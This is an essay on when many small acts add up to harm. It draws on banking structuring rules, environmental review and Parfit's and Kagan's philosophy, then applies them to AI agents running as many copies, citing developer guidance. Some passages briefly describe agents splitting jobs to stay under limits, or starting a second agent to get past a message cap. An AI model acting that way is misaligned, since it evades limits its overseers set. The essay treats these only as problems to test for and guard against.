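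People may try to stay just below a limit like this, so federal law also forbids "structuring". The manual for bank examiners published by the FFIEC, a council of US bank regulators, defines this as making cash transactions of any amount, at one or more banks, on one or more days, alone or with others, in order to evade the reports. A man who splits $38,000 into four deposits of $9,500 on four days triggers no report, but he has broken the law if he split the money to avoid one. A restaurant that deposits its daily takings of $9,500 each evening has done nothing wrong.

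A similar ban would cover the officer in Kagan's footnote, who requests records until noon and starts again at 12:30. Pausing to avoid the limit would itself violate the ban, so the limit wouldn't need a careful definition of a break.

Purpose is hard to prove, though, especially an agent's. An agent may split a job only because it has learned that large jobs fail and small batches go through. An evaluator can test for this by removing the limit, running the job again, and checking whether the agent still splits it in the same way.

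One FinCEN ruling concerns a situation much like that of several copies of one model. A customer gave cash to one agent of a money-transfer company (a person or shop that takes in cash for the company), and later that day gave a second agent $7,000 to wire to the same recipient. Neither agent knew about the other's transaction, but the company knew about both. The duty to report depends on what the institution knows, so the agents' ignorance would seem to be no excuse. Two copies of a model working for one user can likewise be unaware of each other, while the company that hosts them could see what both are doing.

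Even with a fixed threshold, someone has to decide whose transactions to add together. In a case about a man who was the main owner of several businesses, FinCEN said this depends on all the facts and circumstances. Kerr raises a similar problem. Banks can tolerate this uncertainty partly because a single report has little effect, and the customer can still deposit the money. An arbitrary threshold is much easier to defend when crossing it only prompts a review.

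### Counting what everyone else does

Environmental law went further and also counted the acts of unrelated parties. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the effects of major projects before approving them. Regulations issued in 1978 required agencies to add a project's effects to those of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions, whoever was responsible for them, because actions that are minor individually can be significant together. Suppose a river can absorb ten units of waste and factories already discharge nine. A new factory that adds two units will pollute the river, though it would have done no harm as the first factory there.

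Much of this changed in 2025. In April, the White House council that had issued the regulations withdrew them, leaving agencies with the statute and their own procedures. In May, the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, about an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of a remote part of Utah. The Court held that the agency approving the railway didn't have to study the oil drilling and refining it might encourage, because those were separate projects. It also told judges to give agencies considerable freedom to decide where a study should stop.

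The main difficulty with counting strangers' acts is knowing where to stop. Almost every project affects others, and the study of the Utah railway had already run to more than 3,600 pages. An agent can often take other people's acts into account more easily by checking the current state of whatever it is about to add to. Before sending a bug report, for example, it can check how many reports are already waiting. It doesn't need to know who sent them or predict who will send the next one.

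### When adding up is worth the trouble

In *Aggregation and Law*, Porat and Posner (2012) found that US courts usually judge each claim separately but sometimes add claims together, without any consistent reason for the difference. Suppose a plaintiff can show a 40% chance that a company broke a contract and an independent 40% chance that it obtained the contract by fraud. The chance that the company did at least one of them is 64%, but the plaintiff would still lose if the court judged the claims separately, because neither reaches 50%.

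Porat and Posner argue that the law divides wrongdoing into separate claims to make decisions easier, and loses relevant information by doing so. Courts should therefore add claims up when this takes little effort, though Porat and Posner concede that a court may not know when that is. By this reasoning, a company with complete logs has more reason to add up small acts than a judge with an incomplete record.

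But the arithmetic can mislead when one person makes all the requests. Suppose there is a 2% chance that any given person who asks where someone was means harm. If thirty unconnected people ask, the chance that at least one of them means harm is about 45%. If one man asks thirty times, that figure doesn't apply, because only one person might mean harm. His thirty requests may be strong evidence against him, but only because harmless people seldom ask so often.

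Adding acts together can also leave the legal result unchanged. Porat and Posner describe a driver who hits a pedestrian and then the pedestrian's house. Each time, taking more care would have cost slightly more than the expected harm it would have prevented, say $110 against $100, so neither accident was negligent. Together the figures are $220 and $200, so the driver still wasn't negligent. They acknowledge that the result may change for someone who thinks causing harm is always a little blameworthy.

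The result also changes when each act makes the others more harmful. Suppose each answer about Nora is worth 0.1 to the man, in the same units as the harm, and each pair of answers does 0.01 of harm to her. Ten answers are then worth 1 and do 0.45 of harm, while thirty are worth 3 and do 4.35. From the twelfth answer on, each new one does more harm than good, but total harm exceeds total benefit only after the 21st. An agent that compared only the totals would stop about ten answers too late.

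Even when the total harm across many victims is clear, each victim may be unable to prove their own case. In one of Porat and Posner's examples, radiation from a factory raises the number of people who get a fatal cancer each year from 100 to 125. Nobody can tell which 25 cases the factory caused, so under traditional rules all 125 people would lose in court. A regulator can limit the radiation in advance without knowing whom the limit will save. Rules for agents also work in advance, so the people who write them can reduce the risk without identifying the one harmful user among thirty.

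How readily to add up small acts also depends on the consequences for the person who did them. Porat and Posner cite Frederick Schauer and Richard Zeckhauser's argument that a school could reasonably dismiss a teacher after several complaints of sexual harassment, even if no single complaint was sufficient, but that a criminal court should not convict on the same reasoning. Similarly, an agent needs much less evidence to ask the man why he wants to know about Nora than a company needs to close his account.

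### The rules compared

| Rule | What counts | Over what period | Whose acts | What follows | What an agent would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone location records after *Chatrie* | Any request, whatever its size | None | The government's | Usually a warrant | Treat every location lookup as sensitive |
| Mosaic theory | What the records reveal together | The whole investigation | The investigators', perhaps from several agencies | A warrant, once the whole is a search | Review what it has already found about a person before adding more |
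| *Bidder's Edge* | Share of a system's capacity | Now and in the likely future | The defendant's and likely imitators' | An order to stop | Consider the load if others did the same |
| *Hamidi* | Actual or threatened damage to a system | No fixed period | The defendant's, and others' if imitation is likely | No remedy without damage | Hold back only on evidence of strain |
| Cash reporting | Dollars | One business day | One person's, at all branches | A report | Tell the operator when a total passes a limit |
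| Structuring | Splitting to evade a report | No fixed period | Anyone's, alone or with others | Criminal penalties | Never split a job to avoid a limit |
| Environmental review before 2025 | Effects on the environment | Past, present and foreseeable future | Everyone's | A study | Check the existing load before adding to it |

The banking rules best fit repetition, such as the thirty questions about Nora. A company could let its agent answer questions about one private person's whereabouts on up to seven days in any thirty. After that, the agent would have to ask for a reason or alert someone at the company. Seven is an arbitrary limit, but a harmless user who exceeded it would only have to give a short explanation. A ban on splitting would cover a man who opened a second account to restart the count.

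The harm from crawling and bug reports comes mostly from many users acting at once, so a limit on each user does little to prevent it. *Bidder's Edge* and the old environmental rules are better guides because they take into account what other people do. *Hamidi* requires showing that others are likely to imitate the act, which keeps an agent from refusing a harmless request merely because a million similar ones would cause trouble.

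Combination is the hardest to fit. A count works for dollars because they are interchangeable, but the fact that lets someone find Nora may be the second or the fiftieth the agent looks up. Of the rules in the table, only the mosaic theory is based on what the pieces reveal together. It was too demanding for police officers, but an agent can at least apply it to the facts it has gathered itself by checking, before each new answer, what someone could do with all of them.

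## Whether a contribution too small to notice can be wrong

A bank can report a customer's total deposits without deciding whether any one deposit was wrong, but someone choosing whether to act has only the one act to judge, and may fairly say that it will make no noticeable difference. Moral philosophers have debated this excuse since the 1970s, mostly using hypothetical cases about bandits, torturers and shoppers.

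### The bandits and the torturers

In 1975 the philosopher Jonathan Glover described a hundred armed bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's bowl of beans and eats it. A week later the bandits feel uneasy about doing this again, until one of them points out that each bowl holds a hundred beans and nobody can tell whether a meal is one bean smaller. So this time each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry as before, but no bandit has made a noticeable difference to anyone.

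Glover's answer was that a harm too small to notice is still a fraction of a harm, so a bandit who takes a hundred beans has taken the equivalent of a lunch. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on his essay, also covers the different excuse of a chemist who takes a job in a weapons laboratory because someone else would otherwise take it. The chemist's work may do a great deal of harm that refusing the job wouldn't prevent, while the bandits' excuse is that each of them does too little to matter.

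The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, gave the puzzle its best-known form. In the Bad Old Days, a thousand torturers each have one victim. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times, and although the victim can't notice any single turn, together they cause severe pain. In the Harmless Torturers case, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once for each of the thousand victims. The victims suffer just as much, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. In this report's terms, the torturers have replaced repetition with a population effect.

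Three claims about the Harmless Torturers all seem true, but they can't all be:

- The torturers act wrongly because of the pain they cause.
- No single torturer makes a difference that any victim could notice.
- An act can't be wrong because of its effects on people if none of them could ever notice a difference.

Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because of its effects even if no one could notice them. Others have argued that people do notice the effects of at least some single acts.

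### Harms that nobody notices

Parfit argued his case with an example about helping people. A thousand men lie in the desert in painful thirst, and a thousand people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart. The men will share the water equally, so each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint. A hundred people have already poured in their pints, and from then on no man could notice the extra thousandth that another pint would give him.

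If an unnoticeable change can't make pain less bad, the 101st pint leaves the men's thirst as painful as it was, and so does every later pint up to the thousandth. A full pint each would then relieve their thirst no better than a tenth of a pint each, which is absurd. Parfit concluded that a man's thirst can become slightly less painful without his noticing. People make small mistakes about other experiences, so they could make them about pain. On this view, each Harmless Torturer does a tiny harm to each of a thousand victims, and together these harms equal the harm he used to do to one victim.

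For readers who can't believe in unnoticeable pain, Parfit also argued that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. He applied this to groups whose members would cause suffering if enough of them acted, and would cause the most if they all did. The principle also requires that each member know this and believe that enough of the others will act, so it doesn't apply to someone who has no idea that anyone else is doing the same thing.

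Parfit himself raised a weak point in the appeal to sets of acts. If unnoticeable changes don't count, 999 torturers cause exactly as much pain as a thousand, so it isn't true that the victims suffer most when all thousand act. Parfit (1988) later gave up the appeal in *What We Together Do*, a rough draft, writing that "the mistake was mine: we never need to appeal to these effects."

Spiekermann (2014) argues in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects* that an act may be unnoticeable only on the assumption that everyone else's acts stay fixed. Someone who relies on that assumption ignores the risk that their act and other people's will together have a noticeable effect.

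### The act that sets off the harm

Holding each person responsible for an equal share of the total harm fails, as Kagan (2011) explains in *Do I Make a Difference?*. Suppose five people save 25 lives when four of them would have been enough. If each is credited with an equal share of five lives, the unneeded fifth person would seem right to join in instead of saving someone else who will otherwise die.

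Kagan asks instead what each act changes. In his example, a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens only after every 25 sales. Most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 leads a factory farm to raise 25 more chickens. A customer who doesn't know the count has a 1-in-25 chance of adding 25 chickens, or one chicken on average. If the crate held 500, the chance would be 1 in 500 and the average would still be one.

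An act with a one-in-1,000 chance of triggering 1,000 units of harm has an expected harm of one unit. If the act is worth 0.4 units to the person who does it, it does 0.6 units more harm than good on average, even though it does no harm 999 times out of 1,000. In general, if n acts together do B units of harm and g units of good, each act has an expected harm of B/n and an expected benefit of g/n. So if B is greater than g, each act is expected to do more harm than good.

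Parfit had used the same kind of calculation for voting. He put the chance of deciding a US presidential election at about one in a hundred million for a voter in a large, closely divided state. There were then 200 million Americans, so the expected benefit of voting was twice the average American's gain from the better candidate winning.

Kagan adds that if exactly 75 people buy a chicken, any one of them, not only the last, could have prevented the third crate by staying away. If 67 people buy one, none of them could have changed the order by staying away, because the butcher orders two crates for either 66 or 67 sales. Kagan also accepts the awkward consequence that his argument gives no reason against some purchases. If someone reliable tells a shopper that exactly 66 other people will buy a chicken today, the shopper's own purchase has no bad results unless it encourages others.

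### When the trigger is known to be far away

Even without exact sales figures, a shopper may know that one purchase is very unlikely to change production. *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (Budolfson, 2018) describes Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. A purchase would add one shirt to production on average if it had a one in 5,000 chance of triggering the extra 5,000. But it triggers them only if the month's total is exactly 18,001, and after years of steady sales, the chance of that is far smaller. If the chance is one in a billion, the purchase adds 0.000005 shirts on average.

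Budolfson thinks real supply chains have similar buffers. Shops sell out-of-date meat for dog food, and ranchers often raise as many cattle as their land and budget allow, whatever the price. Even small buffers, if reliable, make a trigger very unlikely. He also argues that switching off the lights in one house has practically no effect on how much electricity power plants produce.

Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, replies that buffers leave triggers in place but space them farther apart, and that crossing one may then have a larger effect. Even if ranchers raise the same number of cattle this year, lower profits may persuade some to leave the business later. Richard's customer also knows Richard's sales history and printing rule, whereas hardly anyone buying a chicken knows the equivalent facts, and Hedden doubts that industry experts do either. The expected effect also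 doesn't have to be a whole chicken for the purchase to be wrong. If one chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating a hundred, buying one is wrong even if it adds only about a hundredth of a chicken to the expected number raised.

So Budolfson and Hedden disagree mostly about what people know, which varies from case to case. Hedden accepts that an act can be fine if the person knows the trigger is far away. For example, everyone would starve if nobody produced food, but a librarian can safely rely on other people to farm.

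*When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) also replies that a buffer that excuses one person excuses the group as well. If 500 of Richard's customers stopped buying, he would sell about 14,500 shirts and still print 20,000, so their boycott would achieve nothing. But this holds only for groups too small to use up the buffer, since Richard would presumably stop printing if all his customers stopped buying.

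### Harm without a sharp trigger

The butcher's orders have a trigger because he counts crates. Kagan argues that pain must have one too, though this is less obvious. Suppose a man is wired to a machine with a thousand switches, each of which raises the current very slightly. He reports no pain with every switch off and pain with every switch on. His answer must change somewhere in between, even if only from reporting mild discomfort ten times in a hundred to eleven. Kagan concludes that at least one switch changes how he feels, so anyone who flips a switch without knowing whether it is such a switch risks hurting him.

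Julia Nefsky, who calls this the Problem of Collective Harm, made two objections in a 2011 reply to Kagan. First, people don't report their sensations perfectly, so the man's answer might change at a point where his pain doesn't. Second, without the reports, Kagan's reasoning resembles the sorites, an old puzzle in which losing one hair never seems to make a man bald, yet a man who loses them all is bald. Many people conclude that baldness has a blurred boundary, not that one particular hair makes the difference, and other things that matter morally may be blurred too. If two poor communities have an equal claim to a water supply, giving one of them a few extra drops doesn't make the division any less fair.

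In a later survey, which *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) discusses, Nefsky also doubted appeals to expected value more broadly. She pointed out that a person in these cases has either an extremely small chance of making a difference or a chance of making only a tiny difference. Parfit's voting example partly answers this, because a tiny chance can matter a great deal when the outcome affects 200 million people. In *Making a vague difference* (2024), Gunnemyr judges that Nefsky found serious gaps in Kagan's argument but didn't show that his conclusion was wrong.

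Hedden supports Kagan's conclusion about pain without relying on the man's reports. If each setting were exactly as painful as the one before, the last would be as painful as the first, just as people in a line must all be the same height if each is exactly as tall as the next. The last setting is far more painful, so at least one switch must change the pain, whether or not the man can tell which. Some animals may be unable to compare their pains, but it still matters how much pain they feel.

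Barnett's argument in *No Free Lunch* avoids the sorites. Ten thousand thirsty travelers, who all feel thirst in the same way, stand on a staircase, one to a step. The canteen on the bottom step holds one drop, the next holds two, and the top one holds 10,000. The woman at the bottom suggests that everyone else move down one step while she goes to the top. If one drop never affects anyone's thirst, nobody else suffers more and she suffers much less, so the total suffering falls. But there is still one traveler on each step, with the same canteens. After 10,000 such moves, each supposedly an improvement, everyone would be back where they started. So one drop must sometimes make a difference.

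This argument is strong because each drop lost in any single move comes from a different person, so small losses building up within one person cannot explain the result.

Hedden does think some cases have no trigger. Suppose each switch makes the pain stronger but also changes it from throbbing to burning or back. A slightly stronger burning pain may be neither better nor worse than a slightly weaker throbbing one, nor exactly as bad. Then no single switch makes things worse, although all of them together clearly do. Greenhouse gas emissions may be similar, since a little more warming harms some people and helps others in ways nobody can weigh exactly.

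Flipping a switch can still be wrong in such a case if the person doesn't know how many others will flip theirs. Suppose ten people have switches, and one of them thinks the number of others who will flip theirs is equally likely to be anything from zero to nine. If she flips hers, the total will be somewhere from one to ten, and if she doesn't, from zero to nine. The totals from one to nine are equally likely either way, so flipping her switch replaces a one-in-ten chance of no pain with a one-in-ten chance of the worst pain. This reasoning weakens as she learns more about what the others will do. Under another theory of choice that Hedden discusses, she may flip it anyway, because she can be certain her switch won't make things worse.

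### "What if everyone did that?"

Many people would answer the Harmless Torturers case more simply, by asking what would happen if everyone did the same. Philosophers call this universalization, and Kant's ethics includes a famous version of it. Kagan doesn't use it, because it can condemn an act for results the act itself doesn't have.

Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, tested when people reason this way. In their main story, twenty vacationers fish in a lake, and they can start using a new hook that catches far more fish. If fewer than three people use it, nothing bad will happen, but if more than seven do, the fish will die out by the end of the summer. John wants to use the hook and knows that nobody else will, so his fishing will do no damage.

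The researchers varied how many of the others wanted to use the hook. Of 608 adults, 76% found John's choice acceptable when nobody else wanted to use it, compared with 44% when all the others wanted to but had held back out of concern for the fish.

This could mean that people simply follow what others seem to disapprove of, so the researchers ran a second version with 250 people. In this version, all the vacationers were interested in the hook but were personally committed to traditional fishing. John's choice was accepted by 51% of people if too many hooks would destroy the fish, and by 93% if any number of hooks was safe. In another version, John ran a tour boat and wanted a motor oil that would kill the fish if too many people used it. He had nothing to lose himself, but people's judgments still depended on how many others were interested.

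The researchers also asked people to pick convincing explanations for why various acts were wrong. For acts like overfishing, people accepted "if everyone did that, the outcome would be bad" in 77% of responses, but accepted that the act had harmed someone in only 20%. For acts like hitting a person, they accepted the explanation about harm in 90% of responses. So people seem to use universalization mainly where one act does no damage but many would.

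Even there, not everyone uses it. When each participant judged John's choice for several numbers of interested people, 55% always accepted it and 18% never did. The other 27% changed their answers, mostly around the number of hooks that would kill off the fish. That 27% may be high for people in general, because the researchers excluded half of this experiment's 700 recruits, who had failed questions about the story. Children aged four to eleven, asked about taking stones from a path, showed a weaker version of the pattern, but about four in five gave the same answer whether or not other children wanted stones.

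How people judge doesn't settle whether they judge correctly, and universalization, taken literally, has the well-known problem of forbidding innocent acts. If all 8,000 people in a town went to the same shop at noon, there would be a dangerous crush, but it isn't wrong to buy bread at noon. Levine and colleagues give the example of becoming a dentist, which isn't wrong even though society would collapse if everyone did it. The usual solution is to count only the people likely to act. If 30 people want bread at noon and the shop holds 50, they can all go. The California court in *Hamidi* reasoned similarly when it considered whether anyone was likely to imitate the defendant.

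"Likely to act" could mean everyone who would act if they felt free to, or only those who will actually act. Levine and colleagues use the first meaning, which can include all twenty people at the lake, even if only John is going to use the hook. The test then makes his choice wrong, though two people could use the hook safely. If we count only John, his choice is harmless, but the test adds nothing to an ordinary forecast of consequences. A rule that allowed two hooks on the lake at a time would avoid forbidding safe use, and everyone could follow it.

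The result also depends on how someone describes the act. Letting everybody use the hook would ruin the lake, but letting everybody named John use it probably wouldn't. Levine and colleagues leave open how people choose a description.

### Matching the answers to the harm functions

How much these disagreements matter depends on the shape of H(n). The table shows how much harm different acts add, using the invented formulas from the first section.

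| Shape | First act | 5,001st act | Average over 10,000 acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Threshold | 0 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Accelerating | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Levelling off | 0.2 | almost 0 | 0.002 |

Someone who knows there will be 10,000 acts but has no idea where their own comes in the order should expect it to add the average harm, however unevenly the harm is spread across the acts, because the harm added at all 10,000 positions sums to the total. Kagan's calculation therefore doesn't require a single sharp trigger, but it does require that the person have no idea of their position.

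When harm is proportional to the number of acts, each act adds the same 0.01 units of harm, so it doesn't matter if the agent doesn't know where its act falls in the sequence. Parfit's idea that an act can be wrong because of harm too small to notice is enough to cover this case. Someone who repeats the act a thousand times does a thousand of these small harms.

When harm depends on reaching a threshold, Kagan is right about people who can't tell how close they are to it, and Budolfson is right about people who know they are far away. Since the answer depends on what a person knows, it is worth checking how close the threshold is when that is easy, as it is with a queue of bug reports. Universalization is most useful before anyone has acted, when many people are willing to act and nobody can predict how many will.

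Accelerating harm is difficult to divide among the acts. If any one of 10,000 facts about a person were missing, the harm would be about 1 unit lower. These reductions add up to about 10,000 units, twice the harm done, because each pair of facts is counted once for each of its members. It therefore makes more sense to judge the facts as a set when assigning blame, as Parfit first proposed, but the harm another fact would add is still the right measure for deciding whether to add it.

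The answers conflict most when harm levels off as an act is repeated. The 5,001st person to pass on a secret adds almost no harm and may know it, so the act is not wrong when judged by expected harm. It is wrong under universalization, because the secret would have stayed safe if nobody had felt free to repeat it. The first person to pass it on does the most damage and acts wrongly by both tests.

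## How an agent should decide when many copies face the same choice

When an AI agent decides whether to send a message, thousands of copies of it (instances of the same model running at the same time) may face the same choice, and they will probably all make it the same way. A shopper deciding whether to buy a chicken doesn't decide for the other customers, who have their own tastes and budgets, and most of whom will buy one whatever the shopper does.

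### Why copies choose alike

All copies of a model share the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds. So two copies given the same instructions and the same request will usually reach the same decision. Their decisions can still differ because most systems choose each word with some randomness and real conversations vary in their details.

Suppose an online service can take 1,000 requests a minute and already receives 200. An agent considering one more request expects the total to be 201, so it concludes, almost always correctly, that its request won't cause an overload. But if 900 copies reason this way in the same minute, the service receives 1,100 requests and fails. No single copy could have prevented this by holding back, since 1,099 requests are also too many.

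When people decide separately, their differences offer some protection. If 900 people each toss a coin to decide whether to send a request, about 450 will send one, and the total will almost always be between 400 and 500. Now suppose 900 copies share one line of reasoning that is equally likely to lead them all to send a request or not. The average is still 450 requests, but half the time all 900 arrive together. An evaluator who looked only at average demand would see no difference between the people and the copies.

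One copy's decision works like a rule for every copy in the same situation. Decision theorists disagree about whether a copy should take this into account, since its choice doesn't cause the others to do anything. Some say it should consider only the effects of its own act. Others reply that it can't sensibly plan to act while expecting identical reasoners to hold back. A developer can avoid this dispute because training a model does affect what every copy does, which gives the developer a practical reason to ask which rule works best when all the copies follow it.

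Copies can follow the same rule without all acting at once. If each of the 900 copies randomly picks this minute or the next, the service gets about 650 requests in each, including the 200 from elsewhere, and the average delay is half a minute. Programmers have long added random delays to software for this reason. The agent should use a proper random number generator, because language models asked to name a random number tend to favor the same few.

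### A rule for the whole set

An agent makes a policy-level choice when it chooses the response that is best across all the cases in which it will give that response. If each of n acts brings a benefit of b, and together they do a total harm of H(n), the response has a total value of n × b − H(n). The agent should choose the response with the highest average total value over the values n might take.

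Suppose an agent can save its user two minutes of searching by messaging a volunteer who answers questions for a charity. The volunteer takes one minute to read and answer the message. One message a day is a good trade that harms nobody, but 500 a day would take the volunteer more than eight hours.

Some minutes must count more than others, since someone who can give an hour a day doesn't have eight. If they all counted equally, sending all 500 messages would still do more good than harm, because the users save 1,000 minutes between them. Suppose instead that each minute after the first 60 counts five times as much, because it comes out of paid work or sleep. Sixty messages then save 120 minutes and do 60 minutes of harm, for a net gain of 60. At 80 messages the gain is zero. At 500, the harm is equivalent to 2,260 minutes and the net loss is 1,260.

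The factor of five is invented, and someone has to choose it. The choice is partly about fairness, because the users get the benefit and the volunteer does the work. The figures also leave out that if the volunteer quits, the benefit of every later message is lost.

The agent also has to average the results, not the number of messages. Suppose ten users want to send a message on each of nine days, and 500 do on the tenth. Sending every message gains 10 on each quiet day and loses 1,260 on the busy one, an average loss of 117 a day, even though the average of 59 messages a day looks safe because it is just below 60.

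Receiving such a request also gives an agent some evidence that the day is busy. Only one day in ten is busy, but 500 of the 590 requests over ten days come on that day, so any given request has about an 85% chance of arriving on a busy day. An agent that assumes the day is ordinary because most days are will usually be wrong.

### What Anthropic tells Claude

The closest developer guidance to this rule is in Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave and is used in training them. Anthropic says Claude's decisions are "more like policies than individual choices" because so many people with different aims write to it. The company therefore suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message and look for the best way to respond to them all.

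In Anthropic's example, 1,000 people ask which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined. Most are probably curious or want to stay safe, and the answer is easy to find elsewhere, so Claude can probably tell them what not to mix. It should be more hesitant if the message asks for step-by-step instructions for making the gas. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should refuse them even if only one person in a million would misuse its help. Other tasks are fine even if most of the people asking mean harm, because they could do little damage with the help.

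This exercise is for an agent that doesn't know who is asking. In the chemicals example, one person's misuse doesn't make another's any worse, so the harm is roughly proportional to the number of answers. The volunteer's problem is different because all 500 users may mean well. If they do, an agent that imagined them only to look for bad intentions would find none and send every message. But Anthropic's question, taken literally, covers this case too, because the best response to everyone who might ask depends on what happens when they all get what they asked for.

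Anthropic also lists considerations that affect how much weight Claude should give to a possible harm, including how likely and severe it is, how many people it affects, how much difference Claude's help makes, whether Claude causes it directly, and whether the person affected consented. The list is not meant to be complete, but it doesn't include how often the act happens. The number of people affected comes closest, yet 500 messages to one volunteer affect only one person. Considering how much difference Claude's help makes can even lead Claude to give the harm too little weight, because one more message makes little difference when 499 others are on their way.

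Elsewhere, the constitution says that Claude is in an "unusually repeated game" because it talks with so many people, so a lie that seems kind in one conversation can damage trust in all the others. It also warns that nudging people toward Claude's own views could have an "outsized effect on society". A slant too slight for any user to notice could shift opinion across millions of conversations.

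Anthropic addresses copies most directly in a passage about an agent that discovers what looks like a massive fraud while doing a task. One reason it gives for Claude not to act alone is that Claude's errors can be "duplicated across conversations". An employee who makes a mistaken accusation harms one company, but a flaw in Claude's judgment could lead it to make similar accusations against many. Anthropic adds that thinking in terms of policies can help when a user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces. These passages cover lies, undue influence, rash intervention and disguised misuse, but not a useful, honest act that does harm only because too many copies do it.

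Anthropic can benefit from copies choosing alike when someone tries to seize power illegitimately. Such attempts have needed many people to cooperate, and Anthropic wants Claude to think of itself as one, or perhaps many, of these "many hands". When one soldier in a thousand refuses to fire on protesters, the other 999 can still obey, but if one copy of Claude refuses because of what it was ordered to do, the others probably will too.

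### What OpenAI tells its models

OpenAI reorganized its guidance, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. It explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. One of the new version's five basic values is minimizing harm. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions.

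The foreseeable consequences depend heavily on whether "a model" here means one copy or all of them. One message gives the volunteer a minute's work, but the model's habit of sending such messages may create eight hours' work a day. OpenAI is in a better position to foresee that total than any single copy.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the old one and found two changes that affect repeated acts. One is a note that the model should not get around a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly, so an agent limited to 60 messages shouldn't start a second agent to send the rest.

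The other change is to the principle that the model should control and communicate its side effects. OpenAI moved it from the root level, where only OpenAI can set the rules, to the user level, where a user can explicitly override it. The volunteer's workload is a side effect of what the user wants, so the user who gains from the messages may be able to set aside a principle that protects the volunteer who has to answer them. This may matter less than it seems, since the value of minimizing harm still applies, and Mowshowitz mentions that a Claude model thought users could already override the principle under the old version.

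The Spec also requires the model to treat side effects as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even when a task looks like a test. This guards against an agent that sends 500 real messages because it thinks the volunteer is imaginary. But an agent can't tell from these principles whether the 500th message should count for more than the first. The principles also describe how OpenAI wants its models to behave, which may differ from how they behave now. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article for IT professionals, quotes OpenAI's acknowledgment that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

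### Estimating how many others there are

The policy-level rule depends on n, the number of times the same choice comes up, which an agent rarely knows. A copy normally can't see other copies' conversations, and it may not remember what it did for the same user yesterday. But it can often tell whether n is likely to be closer to one or to ten thousand.

An agent should generally expect other copies to be receiving similar requests when a public event prompted the request, when anyone could have made it, and when it goes to someone who deals with the public. For example, if an airline has just canceled hundreds of flights and a user wants a letter demanding a refund, thousands of other passengers probably want one too. But a user who wants to ask a neighbor to water the plants is probably the only person making that request.

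The agent also has to decide which acts to count together. Levine and colleagues left open how people choose which description of an act to use when they ask what would happen if everyone did the same. For an agent, the best guide is who receives the acts. Sending 500 messages to one volunteer is harmful even if each is worded differently, though sending one message to each of 500 volunteers is harmless. When sharing facts about a person, the agent should count all the facts that the same recipient could combine.

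Sometimes the agent can check the existing load instead of guessing. It can look at how many bug reports are already in a queue, or see whether a charity has asked people on its web page not to write this week. Checking won't reveal messages that other copies are about to send, so it works better for a queue that builds up over days than for a service that can fail within a minute.

Other developers' models are harder to account for. Suppose two developers each have 900 copies that want to use the same service, and each developer trains its model to spread requests over two minutes. Either rule would work alone, but together they produce 450 + 450 + 200 = 1,100 requests a minute. Spreading the requests over three minutes would reduce this to 800, but neither developer can tell that three minutes are necessary without knowing about the other.

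When n is unknown, the simplest rule is to refuse the first act. This protects the volunteer completely, and the agent needs no count, memory or forecast. But the agent also gives up every harmless use, and in most situations nearly all uses are harmless. It would refuse to ask a football coach what time practice starts, because coaches are volunteers and many people have questions for them. Askell and Carlsmith reject this kind of caution in general, writing that unhelpfulness is never trivially "safe".

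### Between sending everything and refusing

The table compares the rules by their net gain in minutes in the volunteer example, assuming nine quiet days of ten requests each for every busy day of 500. The limit of 60 applies to all the copies together. A 12% chance of sending each message brings the expected number on a busy day down to 60.

| Rule | Net gain on a quiet day | Net gain on a busy day | Average per day |
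|---|---|---|---|
| Send every message | 10 | −1,260 | −117 |
| Refuse every message | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each copy sends with a 12% chance | about 1 | about 48 | about 6 |
| All copies share a limit of 60 | 10 | 60 | 15 |

Refusing every message is much better than sending every message, but both are worse than the other two rules. The 12% rule requires no communication between copies and works fairly well on busy days. On quiet days it turns away almost nine in ten users, even though the volunteer would have had time for all of them. A shared limit avoids this because the copies draw on one count, which accounts for the difference between an average of 6 and an average of 15.

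Someone still has to decide who gets the 60 places. Giving them to the earliest requests favors people who write in the morning and people whose agents are fast. The system could keep ten places for urgent questions, but users would soon learn to label ordinary questions urgent.

Slowing down is enough when the problem is a short burst, as with the service that could serve everyone within two minutes. It doesn't help a volunteer who gets 500 messages every day and can answer 60, because the backlog grows by 440 a day however evenly the messages arrive. It also does little to prevent harm from combining information, because thirty facts about where a woman goes can still reveal her routine even if the agent takes a year to supply them.

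Batching means collecting many requests and sending them together. If the 500 users have only 20 different questions between them, and a careful answer takes three minutes, the volunteer can answer all 20 in an hour. This could serve all 500 people instead of 60, so it beats every rule in the table. But it works only if the requests overlap and something has access to all of them. Anthropic's scanner sent curl 45 findings in a single email, but the team still had to review each one.

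Asking users why they want something helps when the danger comes from one person's behavior, such as asking every evening where the same woman is. People can lie, but Anthropic argues that even an unverified reason can make a harmless explanation more or less likely, and that someone who gives a false reason takes on part of the responsibility. Asking doesn't help when the harm comes from 500 users each making the same request, because every one of them will truthfully give a good reason.

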